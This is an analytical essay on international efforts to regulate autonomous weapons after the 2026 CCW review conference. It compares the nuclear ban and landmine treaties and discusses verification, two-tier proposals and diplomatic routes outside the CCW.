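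Russia blocked the conference's agenda on the Monday, and the members never adopted one. According to Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, a clear majority still backed Schialer's timetable early in the week, and about a dozen states supported the one-year deadline. By Thursday evening all the operative parts of the proposal were in square brackets, which diplomats put around wording they have not agreed on. Someone had proposed replacing "negotiate" with "consider and formulate", and "protocol" with "instrument or instruments".

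On Friday night, the supporters of a treaty first accepted an instrument with binding and non-binding provisions that states would presume to be a protocol, and then gave up that presumption. At about two in the morning they were discussing a proposal to "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". This wording no longer guaranteed a treaty, but Russia reportedly objected to both "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions". *UN's Attempt to Regulate Killer Robots Hits a Dead End* (Deen, 2026) reports that Guterres had asked the delegates for "clear prohibitions and restrictions" in a video message that week. By half past three, the proposal no longer included "prohibitions and restrictions", and "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate".

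The choice between "negotiate" and "elaborate" matters because states that agree to negotiate a protocol accept that they are trying to make law, whereas they can elaborate voluntary guidelines. Russia's delegation reportedly said it had no instructions from Moscow to accept negotiations of any kind.

Løvold favours a treaty, much of the bargaining took place behind closed doors, and the final document does not name the objectors. But Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Treaty Talks Collapse in Geneva* (2026), a summary of a report in *The Guardian*, also attributes the collapse to Russian objections after an all-night session. In these accounts, Russia did the blocking in the last hours, while the United States had worked for a non-binding result from the start and got an outcome that did not rule that out.

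Under the final document, CCW/CONF.VII/11, the expert group will meet for ten days a year and report in 2028. It must draft an instrument by consensus, again "without prejudging its nature", and recommend whether states should adopt the result as a binding protocol. This goes slightly further than the 2023 mandate, which covered only elements of an instrument. However, the recommendation also requires consensus, so Russia or the United States can block it in 2028, as they blocked a negotiating mandate in 2026.

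The ICRC called the result a missed opportunity but took the overwhelming support for negotiations as a strong signal. Austria's foreign minister, Beate Meinl-Reisinger, was blunter. She said the outcome was disappointing and that Austria had fought for a stronger negotiating mandate, and she promised to continue, according to Al Bayan's *النمسا تطالب بقواعد واضحة لأسلحة الذكاء الاصطناعي والروبوتات القاتلة* (2026). Kmentt appears not to have commented publicly.

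### The routes outside the CCW

Løvold concluded that states serious about legal rules would now have to pursue them elsewhere. In 2022 Human Rights Watch had judged that states could use either an independent process, like those that banned landmines and cluster munitions, or one begun in the General Assembly, like the one that produced the nuclear ban. It recommended that they choose a process with a common purpose and a firm deadline, in which they could make decisions by vote.

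An Assembly process would follow the nuclear precedent most closely. Its sponsors would need a new kind of resolution that convened a negotiating conference and let it decide by vote. The 98 states that supported a legally binding instrument at the review conference are a better guide to its chances than the 163 votes of October 2026, which were for negotiations within the CCW. Even if the Assembly required two-thirds of those voting yes or no, 98 votes would be enough unless 50 or more states voted against. In 2016 the nuclear powers and their allies mustered only 35 votes against in the plenary. But some of the 98 may be unwilling to leave the CCW, and they have not yet had to choose in a vote. The First Committee's next regular session is in October 2027.

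An independent process doesn't need a UN vote, but it needs a government willing to lead, host and pay for it. The two standard examples, the landmine and cluster munitions treaties, both grew out of disappointment with the CCW. Canada began the landmine process in October 1996, months after the CCW had agreed to only limited restrictions, and governments adopted a ban within a year. Norway started the cluster munitions process after the CCW's 2006 review conference refused to open negotiations, and the treaty was ready in May 2008. A government leading such a process today would face a harder political climate. Le Poidevin reported for Reuters in March 2026 that European states had been leaving the landmine treaty because of Russian threats. In the same report, the expert group's chair, Robert in den Bosch, warned that some countries might pursue a breakaway treaty if the CCW failed to agree.

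States could also finish a text in one forum and adopt it in another. They did this with the Arms Trade Treaty of 2013, which regulates international sales of conventional weapons. Iran, North Korea and Syria blocked consensus at the negotiating conference, so supporters took the finished text to the General Assembly, which adopted it within days by 154 votes to 3, with 23 abstentions. Supporters could take the expert group's draft to the Assembly in the same way in 2028. But the draft would first have to contain rules worth adopting, and Russia and the United States will have a say over every line.

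Austria has not publicly chosen between these routes. On 30 November 2026 its parliament's foreign affairs committee unanimously asked the government to keep seeking a binding ban on autonomous weapons that lack human control over targeting and the use of force. It also asked the government to keep seeking legal rules for other autonomous weapons. APA-OTS's *Österreich fordert Verbot autonomer Waffensysteme und Freilassung politischer Gefangener in Belarus* (2026) reports that the members wanted this done multilaterally, especially through the UN, which could mean either the CCW or the General Assembly. The Greens also called for a national ban, arguing that Austria would otherwise lack credibility abroad. Gudrun Kugler of the conservative People's Party replied that there were reservations about Austria acting alone.

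## Where the comparison fails

Kmentt has himself said that autonomous weapons differ from nuclear ones. *AI takes center stage in target selection and strikes* (Tirone, 2024) quotes him as saying during the Vienna conference that "a classical approach to arms control doesn't work" for autonomous weapons, because they involve a combination of dual-use technologies rather than a single weapons system. Dual-use technologies have both civilian and military uses, like the cameras and image-recognition software in a drone.

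Tirone, a Bloomberg reporter, adds that Kmentt "implied" that countries might have to make do with existing law instead of a new "magnum opus" treaty. This is Tirone's inference, and it makes sense only as a short-term forecast, since eight months later Kmentt called for negotiations on a legally binding instrument. Tirone does attribute to Kmentt the view that enforcing export controls and humanitarian law could help control the weapons.

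The quotation does not rule out a treaty. Project Ploughshares' *Regulating new tools of warfare*, a Canadian study of past agreements, separates structural restrictions, which limit the weapons a state may develop or own, from operational ones, which limit what it may do with them. Cold War negotiators mostly worked on structural limits, for example by counting missiles. Such limits are hard to apply to a weapon made of commercial parts and software. Operational limits are easier, and Kmentt's proposal relies largely on them.

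His second qualification, in his April 2026 speech, was that autonomous weapons are not weapons of mass destruction and will be cheap and "proliferate easily". He repeated that many of their components are dual use.

Dual use alone would not defeat a treaty. The centrifuges that enrich uranium for power stations can also enrich it for bombs, and international inspectors have monitored them for decades. Armies use lasers to measure distances and guide munitions, yet in 1995 the CCW's members banned laser weapons designed to blind people permanently and left other lasers alone. Rosert and Sauer (2020), in *How (not) to stop the killer robots*, note that this is the only outright weapons ban negotiated within the CCW. But autonomy involves no scarce material that inspectors could measure, as they do at uranium plants, and no particular injury that a treaty could prohibit, as the laser ban did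 with blinding.

### A function instead of a thing

Rosert and Sauer describe autonomy as a function that engineers can add to almost any weapon. Its degree can vary over time and between tasks within the same system. This makes it hard to write a ban like the nuclear one, which prohibits an object. A member of the nuclear ban treaty is in breach if it owns a single warhead, whatever it plans to do with it.

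Under the two-tier approach, much more would depend on how an army uses a weapon. The first tier would ban only weapons with no lawful use. The second would allow the rest on conditions. Kmentt's conditions are that the weapons be understandable and predictable, and that their use be limited in area and duration.

The Harpy, an Israeli drone that Rosert and Sauer count as fully autonomous, circles over an area and dives on radar transmitters. Under rules of this kind, a commander might lawfully send it for an hour over a front line where the only radars belong to enemy air defences. Sending it over a busy port for a day could be unlawful, because civilian ships use radar too.

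Under the two-tier approach, a military power could therefore keep many of its autonomous weapons, whereas the nuclear ban requires a nuclear-armed state to give up its whole arsenal. That should make a two-tier treaty easier to accept, but it also makes autonomous weapons harder to stigmatise. Rosert and Sauer point out that stigma relies on a clear line between acceptable and unacceptable weapons, and Kmentt acknowledges that states still disagree about how much predictability and control is enough. He also writes that the expert group's draft of November 2024 did not deal effectively with weapons that target people, so states could agree on a two-tier treaty without addressing his main ethical objection.

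### What an inspector could see

Suppose an army has a small drone with a camera, an explosive charge, a radio and a computer that recognises military trucks. In one setting, the software marks a truck and sends the picture to an operator, and the drone attacks only if the operator approves. In the other, the drone attacks any truck it recognises without an operator's approval. By Kmentt's working definition, the drone is autonomous only in the second setting.

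An inspector who visited the army's warehouse would see the same drone in both cases, and taking it apart would reveal the same parts. Rosert and Sauer write more generally that, from the outside, autonomous weapons might be impossible to tell from remotely operated ones. A drone without a radio would be suspicious, since it could not receive permission from an operator, but the presence of a radio would not prove that anyone uses it.

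The inspector could learn more from the software, but armies would be reluctant to show it because an enemy could use it to work out how to fool the drone. If the code contained both settings, the inspector would know what the drone can do, but not which setting the army would choose in a war. Technicians could also install an update after the inspector left.

Records of each approval would be better evidence. An army could store the picture the operator saw, the time and the response for investigators to examine after a suspicious attack. But the army would have to hand over genuine records, and even these would not establish that the operator thought about the decision. An operator who approves 40 strikes in a minute has followed the procedure without exercising much judgement.

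Nuclear disarmament is also difficult to verify, but inspectors can look for warheads, large plants and radioactive material, and a state that has dismantled its arsenal needs time to build another. An army could break a rule requiring human approval as quickly as it could change a setting. Each side in a conflict would know the other could do this, so both would have a reason to keep the autonomous setting available.

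A rule can be useful without inspections. Soldiers already have a duty to weigh civilian harm before they attack. Inspectors cannot check whether they do, so compliance depends on training, orders and investigations after attacks. Rules on autonomous weapons would work in much the same way, so they would do most to restrain armies that already take the law seriously.

### Many buyers and a war in progress

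Only nine states have nuclear weapons, so most of the governments that voted for the ban were renouncing weapons they had never had. Autonomous weapons have far more potential owners. Tirone reports that Arnoldo André Tinoco, then Costa Rica's foreign minister, said at the Vienna conference that students with a 3-D printer and basic programming knowledge could now make drones capable of causing widespread casualties.

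A treaty on autonomous weapons would have one advantage over the nuclear ban. Because many of its members would otherwise have acquired the weapons, it could change what they buy and use even if the largest producers stayed outside. That also makes joining a real sacrifice for them. Armed groups cannot join, so the most a treaty could do about them is oblige its members to control exports and police their own territory.

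States that joined the nuclear ban did not have to give up a weapon their soldiers were using. No state has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945, whereas Russia and Ukraine are developing machine targeting during one. In *A false choice risks undermining action on autonomous weapons*, Blanchard, a researcher at the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, explains why armies want autonomous weapons. They can operate without a radio signal, they can make up for a shortage of soldiers, and an army can afford to lose cheap ones. Blanchard writes that the use of autonomous weapons in Ukraine causes casualties daily. That claim seems to require a broad definition of the term, since there is little evidence of machines choosing their own targets. But drones that only follow a target chosen by an operator still matter here, because they use much of the technology that full autonomy needs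 and get armies used to relying on it.

### The danger of copying earlier campaigns

Rosert and Sauer studied whether the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots had copied too much from its predecessors. They compared it with the successful campaigns against blinding lasers and anti-personnel landmines, examining how each campaign framed the issue, which people and governments it mobilised, and which forum it used. They mention cluster munitions and the nuclear ban only as examples, so their study does not directly test the nuclear model.

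They found little wrong with how the campaign mobilised support. Like the landmine campaign, it had recruited experts, lobbied governments and built a large coalition. Its framing was weaker. Landmine campaigners could show photographs of people who had lost limbs, and everyone can imagine going blind, but autonomous weapons cause no characteristic injury. The campaign also argued that machines cannot distinguish civilians from soldiers, a claim that better technology might make false.

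The choice of forum was a problem too. The campaign was considering leaving the CCW, as the landmine campaign had done, but only 30 of the convention's members supported a ban on autonomous weapons in early 2020. No government had taken the lead the way Canada did on landmines and Norway did on cluster munitions.

Rosert and Sauer therefore recommended three changes:

- Campaigners should argue mainly that leaving life-and-death decisions to machines violates human dignity, which remains true however accurate the machines become.
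- They should ask for a duty to keep weapons under human control, instead of a ban on a category that nobody can define.
- They should stay in the CCW and press it to take decisions by majority vote, since consensus is its tradition and the convention does not necessarily require it.

The first two suggestions, which are close to Kmentt's case, have held up well, but the third has not. In November 2026 the CCW's members again required the expert group to work by consensus, and the states that benefit from a veto have little reason to give it up. The argument for staying has also weakened, because Austria has since taken the lead in the General Assembly and Stop Killer Robots counts 98 states in favour of a binding instrument. That is, however, a looser demand than the ban that 30 states supported in 2020.

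Both of the study's comparison cases ended in a treaty, so it cannot show whether failed campaigns used the same methods. Rosert and Sauer acknowledge that they cannot say which parts of a strategy matter most.

### A treaty without the military powers

Some Western governments share Kmentt's frustration with the Geneva talks but do not want a treaty that leaves out the major powers. They fear being bound by limits that Russia, for instance, has not accepted. The drone example strengthens this fear, because even a rival that signed could switch to the prohibited setting without anyone noticing. A state bordering such a rival has good reason to question the benefit of joining.

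VCDNP's *The Way Forward on Autonomous Weapons after the Vienna Conference* (2024) summarises an article by Alexander Hoppenbrouwers, then a research intern at the institute. He argues that pushing ahead with a strict treaty could fatally damage the existing talks and produce an agreement with little practical effect. Supporters of a treaty would then lose access to the states whose behaviour they most want to change.

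Hoppenbrouwers proposes combining a lenient binding instrument with stricter voluntary measures to bring in the hesitant states. He admits that this would be very difficult and might not achieve what the supporters of a strict treaty want, but says that preventing harm requires "engaging productively with states that are willing to inflict this harm".

Kmentt answers that insisting on unanimity "effectively guarantees standstill" and lets governments blame others for their own inaction. He also doubts that the two-tier approach would put its members at a disadvantage. Armed forces have had more than ten years to present their interests in the CCW, and he thinks the military value of weapons beyond human control is "unclear at best". He adds that clear rules would also help commanders and manufacturers.

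He also argues on legal grounds that a government that refuses to adopt rules until everyone does is accepting, for itself or its adversaries, weapons it believes would violate humanitarian law. If it would never use those weapons anyway, he says, it loses nothing by promising not to.

Kmentt's argument works well for the first tier and less well for the second. A limit on how long a drone may search for targets could go beyond existing law, so an army that accepted it might give up something useful and lawful. The limit also would not stop an adversary that had not accepted it. Kmentt's argument gives governments a good reason to state what they will not do, but it does not remove the military risk that worries them.

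The CCW's 2026 review conference supports Kmentt's point about standstill. On the last night, supporters of a treaty offered a compromise close to what Hoppenbrouwers had suggested, and it still failed. Leniency may appeal less to the United States and Russia than Hoppenbrouwers hoped. The nuclear and landmine treaties provide some evidence on the separate question of whether a treaty without those two countries would do any good.

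### The nuclear ban's results so far

The nuclear ban treaty has 75 member states, and 26 more have signed but not ratified it, according to allAfrica's *'Nuclear Weapons Do Not Make Us Safer'* (2026). Together they make up a majority of the world's countries. But 122 states voted for the text in 2017, so many of the governments that supported it have not become members.

None of the nine nuclear-armed states has joined the nuclear ban treaty. Democracy Now!'s *100+ Countries Have Signed Nuclear Weapons Ban Treaty* (2026) reports that the NATO countries, Japan, South Korea and Australia, which rely on American nuclear protection, have not joined either.

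The treaty's members held their first review conference in New York from 30 November to 4 December 2026. Arete News' *Nuclear weapons ban advances victim aid as powers remain outside* (2026) reports that they adopted a political declaration and nine decisions by consensus. They agreed to set up an international mechanism to help victims of nuclear use and testing, but postponed creating a trust fund for it. A treaty can do this practical work without the nuclear powers, though their absence limits the work. Neither Britain nor Australia belongs to the treaty, for example, and Karina Lester told Democracy Now! that British tests in South Australia had blinded her father.

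There is little sign that the treaty has changed the policy of any nuclear-armed state. Jiji Press's *1st Nuke Ban Treaty Review Conference Closes with Joint Declaration* (2026) reports that the conference's declaration rejected "the fallacy of nuclear deterrence" but expressed alarm at the growing reliance on deterrence and the modernisation of arsenals. More than 12,000 warheads remain, and the UN expects the number to rise. In February 2026 the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic weapons expired without a successor.

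Austria has described the treaty's record more favourably. In a 2023 statement quoted in Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor's *Austria*, it spoke of "remarkable headway", noting that states had negotiated the treaty, brought it into force, and begun to carry it out and recruit new members. Those are real achievements, but they show the treaty's growth rather than its influence on states outside it. Supporters can reply that stigma works slowly and that arsenals might have grown faster without the ban. That is possible, but it is a poor basis for promising a hesitant government that a treaty on autonomous weapons would restrain Russia.

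### The landmine treaty and the states that left it

The landmine treaty is better evidence that a ban can influence states outside it. China, India and Russia took no part in the negotiations, and the United States tried to weaken the text. Even so, Rosert and Sauer wrote in 2020 that the treaty had almost completely halted the use, production and trade of anti-personnel mines, and that even non-members felt pressure to comply. Landmines also resemble autonomous weapons more than nuclear weapons do, because they are cheap and many armies have used them.

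Since then Estonia, Finland, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland have left the treaty. Poland's withdrawal, the last of the five, took effect on 20 February 2026, according to Global Rift's *The Ottawa Treaty at 29* (2026). Ukraine says it has "suspended" the treaty for the duration of the war, which Canada, the UN and legal experts say the treaty does not allow. Finland is moving to restart landmine production, according to Newdick's *Finland To Build A Million Landmines As Russian Threat Looms* (2026).

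All five border Russia and cited the worsening security situation. *Från umbärlig till nödvändig*, the Swedish defence research agency FOI's study of the Finnish decision, also points to political changes in Finland and the United States, and to Finland's population and economy. It gives most weight to new assessments of Russian strategy and tactics, based on the war in Ukraine.

The withdrawals from the landmine ban cast doubt on Kmentt's claim that weapons beyond human control offer no clear military advantage. The campaign against landmines relied on a similar claim, supported by studies that found mines had little effect on the outcome of conflicts. Finland joined the ban but decided to leave after seeing the war in Ukraine. If autonomous weapons prove decisive there, governments that had renounced them might also reverse their decision.

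The landmine treaty lasted almost three decades before any state left, and most of its members remain. The two-tier approach to autonomous weapons would give states less reason to leave, because it would allow many of these weapons, while the landmine treaty bans every anti-personnel mine. The landmine case suggests that this advantage of the less ambitious design matters most to states that feel threatened.

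### Options between a ban and nothing

Blanchard thinks the dispute over a treaty has obscured other options. He and a colleague found that policymakers were weighing several questions, including how strict the rules should be, whether they should cover human rights and security, and whether to seek them all together or in stages. Some officials value political declarations or guidance on existing law because these can influence behaviour and prepare the way for a treaty. Others fear that a modest agreement would prevent a stronger one.

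Blanchard asks governments to be more open about what they would accept. He acknowledges that this could reveal either more agreement than they expect or so many different priorities that a deal becomes harder. His criticism of an all-or-nothing debate is fair, but the main issue for the United States and Russia in November 2026 was whether the rules would be binding.

His gradual approach has some historical support. All six treaties that Project Ploughshares examined, including the nuclear ban, followed weaker agreements. Austria itself has also worked towards voluntary commitments. In October 2019 it hosted a conference on protecting civilians in urban warfare, after which Ireland led talks on a political declaration about bombing and shelling in towns. More than 80 states endorsed the declaration in 2022, including the United States, which has joined neither the landmine treaty nor the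 nuclear ban.

However, a weak agreement does not become a strong one by itself. The CCW had restricted landmines since 1980, but governments dissatisfied with its rules had to negotiate elsewhere to get a ban.
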